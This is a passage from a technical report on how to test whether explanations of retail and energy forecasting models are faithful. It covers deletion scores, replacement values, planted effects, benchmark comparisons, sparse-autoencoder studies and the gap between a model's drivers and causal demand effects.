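Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. This is usually reasonable to expect, but in some models a small change in the inputs changes which factors drive the forecast. Suppose a tree-based model adds 50 bottles for a promotion if the store sold fewer than 100 last Saturday, and 50 for heat if it sold 100 or more. For a hot Saturday with a promotion, the forecasts after sales of 99 and 101 are almost equal, but a faithful explanation must switch from promotion to heat. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful, since a chart that always credited past sales with 60 per cent and the promotion with 40 per cent would be perfectly stable but usually wrong.

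Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's forecasts match those of the original model. The water store puts up a poster for every promotion, so a surrogate that used the poster instead of the promotion would match the model on every past Saturday. It would attribute the forecasts to the poster, which has no effect on the model. Nobody would notice the error until the store ran a promotion without a poster. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Zhao and Ma treat fidelity as a first check on their surrogate and test faithfulness separately.

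An explanation can also be faithful to the model but wrong about demand. Suppose a clerk records a wholesale order of 500 bottles as last Saturday's shop sales. A faithful chart would show past sales adding 340 bottles to the forecast, compared with the quiet Saturday, and this would help a planner find the mistake. Conversely, "people drink more in hot weather" is true of demand but unfaithful to a model with no weather input. Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring explanations against human answers because a bad forecast needs a faithful explanation as much as a good one does.

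### Deleting inputs and watching the forecast

The most common tests delete inputs and record how far the output moves. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defined two measures for the k inputs that an explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = f(all inputs) − f(all except the top k)

sufficiency = f(all inputs) − f(only the top k)

If the ranking is right, deleting the top inputs should change the output a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those inputs should change it little (low sufficiency). In *ERASER*, f is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. For forecasts, Zheng and colleagues divide the size of the change by the change when every input is deleted. Their score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

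For the water forecast of 160 bottles, deleting an input here means setting it to its value on the quiet Saturday, when the forecast was 80. Deleting every input therefore lowers the forecast by 80 bottles. The table shows the result of deleting each input that an explanation might rank first.

| Input ranked first | Forecast without it | Forecast with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Score |
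|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 110 | 110 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Heat | 130 | 90 | 0.375 | 0.875 | −0.5 |
| Past sales | 140 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The Shapley values are exact and rank the promotion first, with 40 of the 80 bottles, but the score is still 0. No other input would score higher, so the test does favour the right ranking, but a reader who saw only the 0 would think the explanation had failed.

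The score is low because the influence is spread out. When inputs interact only in pairs and all push the forecast the same way, as in the water formula, the score equals twice the top inputs' share of the credit, minus 1. The promotion has half of the credit, which gives 0. If it had 72 of the 80 bottles, the score would be 0.8, but the attribution would be no more exact. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect in DLinear, the simple linear model from the third section. Its attributions follow exactly from its weights, yet they scored between 0.39 and 0.84. The score is therefore useful for comparing two explanations of one forecast, but poor for comparing explanations of different models.

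The score also depends on the number of deleted inputs. An explanation that selects every input gets a perfect score, because deleting them all changes the forecast by the full amount and keeping them all leaves it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues got this result when they removed the limit on how much history their model could use, and they call the score of 1.0 vacuous. In their main comparison, they let each method select only as many inputs as their own model used for the same forecast. *ERASER* instead averages scores over several selection sizes, from the top 1 per cent of inputs to the top 50 per cent.

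Heat and past sales have the same score and the same Shapley value, but comprehensiveness is higher for heat, while sufficiency is better, meaning lower, for past sales. The two measures rank them differently because heat adds 30 bottles alongside a promotion and only 10 alone, whereas past sales add 20 in either case. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. They conclude that better measurement won't remove the conflict and that people have to choose the test that fits the explanation's use.

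Infidelity tests the sizes of the numbers. It is the average of

(change that the attribution predicts − actual change in the forecast)²

over many changes to the inputs. Suppose the test deletes one water input at a time. The Shapley values predict drops of 40 for the promotion, 20 for heat and 20 for past sales, and the actual drops are 50, 30 and 20. The infidelity is (100 + 100 + 0) / 3, or about 67. A chart that listed the actual drops would have an infidelity of zero, but its numbers would add up to 100 bottles when there are only 80 to explain. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot detect errors of size at all. Multiplying every number on the chart by ten would leave both unchanged, because they depend only on the ranking.

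Influential inputs with opposite effects might also look irrelevant when they are deleted together. In TiRex-2's forecast for the Madrid holiday, the weekday and holiday profiles nearly cancelled out. Deleting both might barely change such a forecast.

Deleting any input may move a forecast a little, so a good test includes a control. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) replace the past values that an explanation ranks highest. A forecast step passes only if it moves by at least a set percentage, and by clearly more than when they replace random or low-ranked values.

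Researchers keep using comprehensiveness and sufficiency partly because they take little computation. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) also cites a comparison with four other measures, in which these two were good at ranking more faithful explanations above less faithful ones. But that evidence comes from language models, where deleting a word leaves a shorter text. In a demand forecast, a deleted day of sales usually has to be replaced with another value, as it does when computing Shapley values.

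### What to put in place of a deleted sales figure

Suppose the water store sells 70 bottles on an average day and 95 on a typical summer Saturday. Last Saturday it sold 100, and a tester wants to remove that figure from the inputs to the forecast of 160.

| Replacement for last Saturday's 100 | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 80 | 80 |
| Average day, 70 | 136 | 24 |
| Typical summer Saturday, 95 | 156 | 4 |
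| "Missing" flag | Depends on the model's training | |

With zero, past sales look more important than the promotion, whose removal lowers the forecast by 50. With the seasonal norm, past sales hardly seem to matter. The model and the forecast are the same in every row.

Zero is a poor replacement value because it would represent a Saturday when the shop was closed. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) rejected zeros in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, their study of store sales and electricity use. They also rejected random noise because it adds peaks and slopes that a model may react to. Instead, they used averages from either the history being explained or the whole data set. Many other researchers first rescale each series to an average of zero, so their "zero" is an average value. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series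 Attributions* (2025) also tested a range of constants from two standard deviations below the average to two above.

Filling in an average can still produce a history that never occurs, a problem that also affects Shapley programs. For example, replacing 12 hours of electricity load with the average gives a flat line where there should be a night-time dip. The forecast may then change a lot even if those hours were unimportant. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this kind of problem a critical flaw that makes evaluations unreliable.

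The seasonal norm looks like a more realistic replacement for deleted values. Zheng and colleagues use the daily profile that their model has learned, shifted to the window's own level. The test therefore counts only departures from the profile and gives the ordinary daily rhythm no importance. For models without a learned profile, they use the window's average, so the scores they compare across models come from different kinds of deletion.

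Flagging a value as missing avoids inventing any history, if the model can forecast with gaps as Chronos-2 does. But weeks without stock are sometimes treated as missing too, as in Szabłowski's winning entry in the VN2 competition. A model trained on such data may have learned that a missing week means an empty shelf, so flagging last week's sales as missing could raise the forecast.

The choice of replacement for deleted values can reverse the result of a comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that their Shapley ranking beat a rival method in 24 of 27 runs when they filled in training averages, but in only 3 when they filled in the best guess from the remaining values. They had also used training averages to compute the ranking, so the test it passed treated missing inputs the same way the ranking did. A deletion score means little unless the tester states the replacement, and a result that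 holds for two different replacements is more convincing.

### Retraining, planted effects and scrambled weights

One way to avoid unfamiliar histories is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", a test that Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. The tester deletes the top-ranked inputs from all the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the inputs mattered.

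But this test measures the loss of accuracy in a retrained model rather than the original. If a tester deletes the promotion from the water data, the new model can learn from the poster instead and be just as accurate. The promotion then looks unimportant, although the original model relied on it and ignored the poster. The test also needs a new training run for each number of deleted inputs, while *ERASER*'s measures reuse the existing model.

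Another approach is to add an effect of known size to the data and check whether the explanation recovers it. Zhao and Ma illustrate this with an item that costs $10 one day and $11 the next. They assume the extra dollar reduces demand by 10 units, so they change the second day's sales from 102 to 92. After doing the same across the data, they retrain the surrogate and compare the price's Shapley values with the added effects, finding a correlation of 0.961.

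A correlation shows that the attributions rise and fall with the true effects, but not that they are the right size. If every attribution were half the planted effect, the correlation would still be 1. The procedure also tests only a single effect without interactions, and Zhao and Ma warn against assuming that the result holds for the other inputs. Because they retrain the surrogate on the changed data, the test shows that Shapley values can recover what the surrogate learned, but not that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the original ensemble.

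Researchers can also generate whole data sets, so they know which past values affect the future. Zheng and colleagues built series with a daily cycle, background waves that have no effect on the future, and a short pulse that does. In a harder version, they added a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the series as a decoy. They marked only the original pulse as the correct answer and scored each explanation by the probability that it ranks a marked time step above an unmarked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

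The researchers' own model scored only 0.09 to 0.36 on the version with the decoy when the penalty on how much history it used was weak, because it had chosen the decoy. Its explanation was still faithful, because the forecasting step receives nothing from the patches the model leaves out. The answer key was based on how the researchers made the data, but a model may forecast the data in a different way. An explanation can therefore fail this kind of test because it describes the model correctly.

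In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) scored the same explanations against an answer key and with deletion tests. They hid patterns in noisy series and trained neural networks to sort the series into two classes. The rank correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so an explanation that did well on one test often did badly on the other. One possible reason is that a model needs only part of a pattern, such as the moment when the level jumps. A forecasting model might similarly recognise a week-long promotion from its first day, and an answer key that marked all seven days would penalise an explanation that correctly highlighted only the first.

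For simple models, we can calculate the correct explanation of the model itself and use it to check an explanation method. In a linear model, an input's exact Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the reference. For past sales in the water formula, that is 0.8 × (100 − 75) = 20 bottles. Zhao and colleagues checked their sampling method against such values for DLinear and recovered them exactly. This confirms that the program does its arithmetic correctly, but it is little evidence of how well its results describe a complex model.

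The last check is to scramble the model's weights and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this for image models in 2018 and found that some popular methods produced almost the same picture after scrambling. In forecasting, a display that always highlights yesterday and the same day last week would look sensible but fail this check. Passing does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a display of random highlights would also change and pass.

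Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to produce numbers that add up to the forecast trivially pass a test of whether they do, though some vendors may point to this result. A chart that credited all 80 extra bottles to heat would also pass.

### How much faithfulness a decision needs

Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, expect every simplified explanation to be wrong somewhere. They want researchers to measure when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model or kind of input. Shanklin and colleagues add that the setting can narrow the choice of test. American lenders, for instance, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so a test there should check whether the notice names the right factors.

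For some planning decisions, an explanation only needs to get the sign of an input's effect right. A planner checking whether a forecast already allows for a promotion, for example, needs to see that the promotion raised it. A wrong sign would do more harm than a wrong size, since it could lead the planner to override the forecast in the wrong direction. An easy way to check the sign is to change the input, rerun the model and see which way the forecast moves.

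Other decisions depend on how the explanation ranks the inputs. A grid operator with a few minutes to spare needs to know which input to verify first. If the temperature forecast had the largest effect, the operator can compare it with a newer one. Swapping the seventh and eighth inputs would do no harm, so it is reasonable to run a deletion test on the top few, with random inputs as a control.

The size of an attribution matters when somebody uses it in a calculation. Suppose a category manager adds up the promotion's Shapley values for 200 drinks like the water, to see how far the forecasts would fall without the promotions. The total would be 2,000 bottles too low, or 10 for each drink. For a single input that the planner can change, the what-if forecast is better than any attribution, because it is the model's own output.

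At any level, the test should cover the forecasts that people will question. Most products are not on promotion on most days, so an average over the whole year is a poor measure of whether the explanation gives promotions the right number. A retailer would learn more by testing promoted products, holidays and new items separately.

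## How faithful explanations of forecasts have proved in tests

Researchers tested explanations of time-series classifiers, which sort series into categories, before they tested explanations of forecasts. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) created 70 artificial data sets in which a known block of inputs distinguished two classes. They trained several kinds of neural network to tell the classes apart and checked whether common attribution methods found the block. The networks classified more than 95 per cent of series correctly, but most combinations of network and method failed to find the block. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every input at each one. A store manager given such an explanation would correctly be shown that last Saturday mattered, but would see price, promotion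 and weather marked as equally important.

The same study gave a reason to distrust deletion tests. Deleting the inputs that a method ranked highest sometimes made accuracy collapse, but the methods that produced the steepest drops were usually the worst at finding the right inputs.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, objected that a network may need only part of a planted signal and may also use information outside it. They corrupted random parts of the series during training, so that inputs with parts deleted later would resemble the training data. In one example, four methods highlighted very different stretches of the same heart trace when explaining the same network's output, although three of the four estimate Shapley values.

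A demand model forecasts many future steps, each of which may depend on different inputs, whereas a classifier produces one label. Ozyegen and colleagues were among the few who tested explanations of forecasts early on. Most of the evidence on forecasting models dates from late 2025 and 2026.

### Planted effects

Hertel and colleagues ran the most complete test with a known answer. They generated 120,000 two-week stretches of artificial hourly load from rules that used past load, the hour, the weekday, the month, holidays and an invented multiplier. Two other inputs were noise. They applied Shapley's formula to the rules themselves to calculate how important each input should be, then compared several explanations with the results.

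The attributions from their own model, SHAPformer, were close to correct for every input except the month, for which they were too low. The month's effect was about as small as the random noise in the data, so the model may barely have learned it. The standard permutation program, applied to an ordinary transformer, gave the wrong importance to past load, the hour and the weekday. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) has one set of weights for past inputs and another for future inputs. Neither set resembled the correct answer, nor did any weighted sum of the two. Yet the TFT had learned the patterns, since it forecast as accurately as the ordinary transformer (both had an RMSE of 0.059, against 0.060 for SHAPformer).

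This result is stronger evidence against the TFT's weights than against the permutation program. As Hertel and colleagues acknowledge, the ordinary transformer may have learned to forecast in a way that differs from the answer key. The noise inputs provide clearer evidence, since no network could gain much from them. The permutation program gave them almost no credit. The TFT gave them some, as it does any useless input, because its weights are always above zero.

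For real load data there were no known correct explanations to compare against, so the researchers judged the explanations by what they knew about electricity demand, which tests only plausibility. They argue that SHAPformer's explanations are probably more faithful on the real data too, because they were on the artificial data. The argument is reasonable for ordinary weeks, but the rules behind the artificial data included nothing like the long Christmas break, when operators would most want an explanation.

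In retail data, the surrogate that Zhao and Ma tested recovered a planted price effect with a correlation of 0.961, but the conditions were easy. Each of their 70 series adds up the sales of one department in one store, on average more than 400 products, which smooths out most of the randomness. A department has no single price, so Zhao and Ma invented one and gave it a regular effect, whereas real prices, promotions and holidays overlap and interact. The surrogate also imitated the original ensemble much less well on series that were about as predictable as noise, as most single-product series are.

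### Two inputs with the same information

Zhao and colleagues, who developed TempShap, tested a different difficulty by giving a model two almost identical copies of one useful signal and checking how much credit each explanation method gave the pair. A promotion flag and a discount column could form such a pair.

Suppose the water store takes the temperature from two weather services, its model adds 15 bottles to the forecast for each service that reports heat, and the forecast with both is exactly right. If one service drops out, the forecast misses by 15 bottles, a squared error of 225. If both drop out, it misses by 30, a squared error of 900. A method that removes one input at a time credits each service with 225, or 450 together, which is half of what the pair contributes. Shapley values also count the case where the other service is already missing. In that case, restoring one service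 cuts the squared error by 675, from 900 to 225. Each service's Shapley value is the average of 225 and 675, which is 450, and the two add up to the full 900.

The experiment gave the same result. When the copies were nearly identical, removing one input at a time credited the pair with 50 per cent of its joint value, while TempShap credited it with 104 per cent. When the copies were only weakly related, the two methods gave similar results, and both varied widely between runs.

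But the advantage depended on how the researchers grouped the inputs. TempShap treats each input at each hour separately. When they computed exact Shapley values for each input's whole history instead, the two copies together received about three and a half times their joint value, and the split between them varied from run to run. Removing one copy's whole history while keeping the other's gave the model combinations of inputs it had never seen. A planner would see a greatly inflated value for the weather, even though the calculation was correct.

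### Deletion tests

Zheng and colleagues scored explanations of forecasts 96 steps ahead by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The score is near 1 when the selected inputs account for almost all of the change that deleting every input would cause. The table shows part of their results. Occlusion replaces one patch of history at a time and records how much the forecast changes. Integrated gradients changes the input gradually from a reference to its actual value and adds up the forecast's response to each part of the input. Dynamask searches for the best selection of inputs separately for each forecast.

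| Explanation | Model explained | Power transformers, hourly | Power transformers, 15-minute | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own mask | IB-Forecast | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Random selection | IB-Forecast | −0.68 | −0.55 | −0.59 |
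| Exact attribution | DLinear | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Attention-based weights | TFT | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

The first five rows are comparable because they cover explanations of the same model. IB-Forecast is unusually useful for testing other methods because its forecasting step receives only the patches that its mask leaves open, so researchers know much of what a correct explanation should show. Occlusion found most of this, and Dynamask did poorly even with 500 rounds of searching for each batch of forecasts.

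The mask's own high score is less informative, because the researchers deleted patches the same way the model closes them, by replacing them with its learned daily profile. Deleting closed patches therefore changes nothing in the forecasting step unless the altered history causes other gates to open. The score confirms that the model works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the mask would beat occlusion under another deletion rule.

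The last two rows explain different models. On the hourly data, the exact attribution for DLinear scored less than half as high as the occlusion estimate for IB-Forecast. The test let each explanation select only about 14 per cent of the inputs, and DLinear spreads influence across the whole input window.

The same problem arises with a simple average. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of the last seven days, each of which was seven bottles above normal, so each day adds one bottle to the forecast. If the test limits an explanation to one day, deleting that day removes one of the seven extra bottles, and keeping only that day removes six. The score is 1/7 − 6/7, or −0.71, which is the highest any explanation could get. A retailer that rejected explanations with negative scores would therefore reject a perfect explanation of a model that is easy to understand.

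Spread-out influence does not explain the TFT's score of −1.48, because the score can't fall below −1 if all inputs push the forecast in the same direction. On the hourly data, keeping only the inputs with the largest weights moved the forecast more than twice as far as deleting all the inputs. Either those inputs had effects that others normally offset, or the model reacted badly to such a partial history. Either way, an operator who studied only the highlighted hours would misunderstand the forecast.

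Li and colleagues at NVIDIA published another deletion test in August 2026. They explained 72-step forecasts from a foundation model called MOMENT, replaced the highest-ranked past values, and counted the forecast steps that changed by at least a set amount. Their own method, semantic flow, measures how much the model's internal state changes as each new value enters the history and gives older changes less weight.

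| Explanation | Power transformers | Weather | Exchange rates | Influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 13.9% | 7.4% | 17.3% | 17.0% |
| Attention weights | 21.8% | 54.2% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 48.5% | 83.8% | 76.1% |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% | 64.8% | 67.6% | 44.4% |
| Semantic flow | 99.1% | 96.3% | 88.9% | 67.1% |

TimeSHAP, the Shapley method that groups older history, passed the test at almost every step on the power-transformer data but at fewer than half the steps on the influenza data, with the same model and pass rule. A retailer therefore can't assume that a method that does well on one kind of data will do well on another. Integrated gradients did better than TimeSHAP on two data sets and worse on the other two.

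Attention weights did worse than a random ranking on two of the four data sets. The researchers also compared the effect of removing the highest-ranked values with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones. For attention, removing the lowest-ranked values changed the forecast more on three data sets, although the difference was tiny on the weather data. For integrated gradients, removing the highest-ranked values changed the weather forecast more, but the method had a lower pass rate than attention on that data. Two measures in one study can therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

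The semantic flow study lacks a control it needs, a fixed chart that always highlights the last few values. Semantic flow's rule for discounting older changes favours recent values whatever the model does. If MOMENT depends mostly on the last few values, the fixed chart might pass just as often. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### When every team wins its own test

SHAPformer came closest to its developers' answer key, IB-Forecast's mask scored highest on all three of its developers' data sets, and semantic flow was best or tied for best on three of four. These results need not reflect bad faith. Developers usually base a method and its test on the same idea of what a missing input is, so the test favors the method.

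The TempShap study shows how much this can matter, because Zhao and colleagues also ran the test with a rule that did not match their method. Their advantage over the simple method of removing one input at a time disappeared, as it did against the rival discussed in the previous section. TempShap's ranking beat the simple method in 26 of 27 runs when they filled in averages, but in only 11 when they estimated the missing values from the remaining ones. Under the second rule, a version of their ranking that ignored whether an input had raised or lowered the error performed best. However, on the power-transformer data, the second rule's estimates were worse than plain averages for 22 of the 72 deletions they checked. Zhao and colleagues leave the reason for the reversal open.

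Findings that hold across different test designs deserve the most weight. Attention-based weights did badly in three studies by different teams. In one, the important inputs were known in advance, and the other two deleted inputs in different ways. Each team was promoting a rival method, but the failures were large. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley methods all did much better than random selection in the tests that included that control, so they do pick up something real about the model, but the tests do not support a stable ranking among them.

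### When two charts disagree

Planners may see this uncertainty when two charts explain the same forecast differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They judged disagreement by which inputs ranked highest, the order of those inputs, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

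Sarpong and Commey cite measurements on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation between widely used explanation methods was below 0.5. With five inputs, the correlation is 0.5 if the first and third inputs swap places between the two rankings and the fourth and fifth do too. A planner would then check the promotion first when using one chart and the weather first when using the other. These measurements come from general machine learning, and methods may conflict more or less often on demand forecasts.

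Sarpong and Commey add that such conflicts are informative only if the methods use the same reference and treat missing inputs the same way. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. They recommend first checking that both charts explain the same output and group the inputs the same way. For a demand forecast, that means both charts explain the same day or the same week's total and divide the history the same way.

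Zhao and colleagues tested whether TempShap's account of when an input mattered changed if the reference values were random draws instead of averages. For nine combinations of model and data set, they measured the average position in a 24-step history, weighted by importance. Changing the reference moved that position by at most 1.4 steps. This is weak evidence that the two references give similar importance to particular hours, because most of the importance profiles were nearly flat, and the average position of a flat profile is the middle of the window whichever reference is used.

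A planner can settle a disagreement about how a promotion affected the forecast by rerunning the model without the promotion, but has no such direct test for the effect of last month's sales.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers look for the patterns a network has learned instead of dividing a forecast among its inputs. Each layer of a network represents a stretch of history as a list of numbers, and one number may be part of many patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope each stands for one recognisable thing, such as a weekly cycle.

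Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, an older relative of the Chronos-2 model that Decathlon uses. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features and covered one of six points in the network. To name the features, Mishra ran artificial series with known trends, cycles and jumps through the model and recorded which features responded. Features for sudden upward jumps were common in the middle of the encoder, which processes the history, and features for seasonal patterns were concentrated in its last layer.

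Mishra then switched off features one at a time and measured the forecast error. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, which he takes as evidence that the model uses every feature tested. In the last layer, though, most of the harm probably came from replacing the layer's numbers with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. In the larger of two runs there, each of 200 removals raised the error by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, and removing all 200 together did no more damage than removing one.

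The evidence is better for the middle of the encoder, where removing the most important feature did about 30 times as much damage as removing a typical one. Removing 64 features raised the error from 2.6 to 25.3. Mishra concludes that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising regular cycles, at least on the power-transformer data he used.

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found much less in PatchTST, a transformer that reads history in segments. His small, one-layer version forecast about as well as the published model. Increasing the number of autoencoder features eightfold from the smallest size changed the forecast error by only 0.214 per cent on average. Multiplying the most active features by five moved the forecasts by about 3 per cent of a standard deviation. He suggests that standard forecasting benchmarks may not need rich internal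 patterns, which would help explain why simple linear models do well on them. The two studies are compatible, since Chronos-T5-Large has 710 million parameters and was trained on many kinds of series.

Yıldırım also cites work showing that sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in a network with random weights, so a convincing name for a feature is not evidence that the model learned it. Liu and Xie (2026) also say, in *TSAE*, that the meanings of features need separate checks. Their autoencoder reproduced PatchTST's activations more accurately than four others, but its features did not consistently match measurable patterns such as slope or volatility.

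*TimeSAE* (2026) uses sparse features to explain models without looking inside them, including TimeGPT, which researchers can reach only through its developer's interface. The method removes part of a series by switching off some of the features, so it needs no replacement value.

A planner could not use these findings to decide Saturday's order, because Mishra could name only 17 per cent of the features, and the names describe shapes in a series, not prices or promotions. Developers might find them more useful. If Chronos reacts strongly to sudden jumps, it could treat a week of zeros from an empty shelf as a collapse in demand. A retailer could test this by adding such a week to a product's history and comparing the forecasts.

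### Promotions, slow sellers and empty shelves

These tests barely cover the three situations that cause planners the most trouble. The deletion tests used data on power transformers, weather, exchange rates and influenza. None of the data included a promotion calendar, so the tests don't show whether an explanation attributes the right share of a forecast to a planned promotion.

Many retail products sell on only a few days a month, and the usual scores are unreliable for them. Li and colleagues count a forecast step as moved if the change is large relative to the forecast. If a slow-selling product's forecast is 0.2 units a day, a change of 0.02 units counts as 10 per cent, although it would not alter any order. Zheng and colleagues divide by the change that results from deleting all the inputs. That change is close to zero for a product whose forecast is always close to its average, so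 the score can vary widely.

Planted effects are also harder to use on slow sellers. Suppose a product sells 0.5 units a day and researchers plant a promotion that raises this by half for two weeks. Expected sales rise from 7 units to 10.5. If sales vary as random arrivals do, the standard deviation over those two weeks is about 3, so the effect of one promotion is barely distinguishable from chance. A model may never learn the effect, and a faithful explanation of that model would then show no promotion effect. Researchers would first have to switch the promotion on and off in the trained model's inputs to see what it had learned, then compare the explanation with that result.

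To test explanations of forecasts affected by stock-outs, researchers need to know the demand that the sales records missed. They could take products that never ran out, cap the recorded sales in some weeks as if the shelf had emptied, and train a model on the altered records. A useful explanation would trace low forecasts to the capped weeks, where a planner could recognise the cause. Zhao and Ma suggest more simply that when a forecast is zero because of a business rule, such as one for stock-outs or discontinued products, the screen could state the rule. This would help the planner more than a list of Shapley values that add up to zero sales.

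## Why a driver of the forecast need not be a cause of demand

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. A manager considering cancelling Saturday's water promotion needs to know what customers would do without it, but "the promotion effect" can refer to three different numbers of bottles.

| Question | Bottles | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the promotion's share of the rise from 80 on the quiet Saturday to 160? | 40 | Shapley value |
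| How far does the forecast fall when someone switches the promotion off in the model? | 50 | What-if forecast |
| How many fewer bottles would customers buy if the store cancelled the promotion? | Perhaps 25 | Causal effect |

The formula alone gives the first two answers, but finding the causal effect also requires knowing how the manager picked the promotion dates. Suppose the store promotes water whenever there is a festival in town. Without a promotion, it would sell 110 bottles on an ordinary hot Saturday and 135 on a hot festival Saturday. On the festival Saturday, the promotion adds 25 bottles, for a total of 160. The formula has no input for festivals, so it attributes the whole 50-bottle difference between 110 and 160 to the promotion.

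If the manager cancels the promotion on a festival weekend, the what-if forecast is 110 and the ordering rule gives a stock target of about 120 bottles, but customers will want about 135. If the manager adds a promotion on an ordinary hot Saturday, the model forecasts 160 and the store sells about 135. As long as the manager runs promotions only on festival weekends, the forecast of 160 is right on average, so the problem does not show up in accuracy figures.

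### How a forecaster learns the wrong effect

Retailers often set prices and promotions with expected demand in mind. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, describe the consequence with two quantities. E[q | p, x] is the average sales q that accompanied price p and the other recorded inputs x in the past, and a forecasting model learns this. E[q | do(p), x] is the average sales that would follow if the retailer set the price to p, whatever its usual reasons for choosing prices. In a simple market where discounts deepen when the retailer expects strong demand, they derive

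learned price effect = β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

Here β is the true price elasticity, roughly the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. The symbol ξ stands for demand conditions missing from the data, such as the festival, and δ measures how strongly the price falls when ξ is high. Var denotes variance.

For example, if the true elasticity is −2, δ is 0.3, and the standard deviations are 0.25 for ξ and 0.15 for the logarithm of price, the model learns an elasticity of about −2.83. It then forecasts that a 10 per cent price cut will raise sales by 35 per cent, when the true figure is 23 per cent. More data from the same retailer would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. If a retailer instead marks down whatever isn't selling, the model underestimates the effect of a price cut, because low prices coincide with weak demand.

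Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, measured this error for the world model described earlier, which splits a forecast into a baseline and a lift. Iyer simulated weekly sales for 20 items in 18 stores, with preset effects for promotions, displays and prices. When the simulated merchants planned at random, the world model overstated the lift by 14 per cent in one training run, and LightGBM overstated it by 9 per cent. When the merchants promoted more often in weeks of high unrecorded demand, the world model overstated the lift by 33 to 40 per cent and LightGBM by 26 per cent.

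The world model's forecasts were more accurate in that second setting, because a planned promotion was a sign of a strong week. Its explanations also passed most of Iyer's checks. The parts added up, the explanations agreed across training runs, deeper price cuts raised the forecast, and the lifts were consistent with actual sales and with LightGBM's lifts. Comparing a model with the data, or with another model trained on the same data, cannot reveal an error that the data contain.

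Past sales can include the effect of earlier promotions. If last Saturday's sales were high because of a promotion, the 20 bottles that the Shapley values attribute to past sales are also an effect of promotion. The true after-effect may even be negative, since customers who stocked up last week buy less this week. Iyer's generated data include a 15 per cent dip after a promotion. A what-if forecast for a whole campaign therefore has to switch the promotion off in every week and carry the resulting change in sales forward, instead of using the recorded past sales.

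Empty shelves make a model understate the promotion effect, which can offset part of the error from the festivals. If only 140 bottles were in stock on each hot Saturday with a promotion, the model would put the effect at 30, close to the true 25. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that stock can also limit recorded sales at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A model that uses stock as an input may forecast higher sales when stock is high, because buyers order more before weeks they expect to be busy. A planner could then wrongly conclude that ordering more bottles increases sales.

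Other inputs are proxies for a cause missing from the model's inputs. Suppose the town's largest employer pays wages on Fridays and people shop the next day. A readable model shows "Saturday +15", which correctly describes how the model works and forecasts well until the employer moves payday. The Favorita data mark paydays, so a model can separate their effect from that of Saturday. Iyer deliberately created a proxy by shuffling the prices in the training data so that the models could not learn from them. Because promotions usually came with a price cut, they appeared to have roughly twice their true effect in the models' explanations.

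A model may also learn a real effect and apply it where it does not hold. Most price changes in retail data are temporary cuts, and shoppers respond to those far more than to lasting changes. Iyer set the elasticity at −2.5 for temporary cuts and −0.5 for regular prices, but the world model responded to a lasting change with an elasticity between −2.4 and −3.3. A manager relying on the world model would expect a permanent 10 per cent price rise to reduce sales by 20 to 27 per cent, when the true loss is about 5 per cent. LightGBM, whose inputs include recent prices, came much closer to the true elasticity, at −0.64 and −0.70.

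### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether Shapley values should reflect the model or the relationships in the data. The two sides fill in missing inputs differently. One method, which researchers call interventional, gave the water store's poster no credit. The other, which they call observational, gave the poster half of the promotion's credit.

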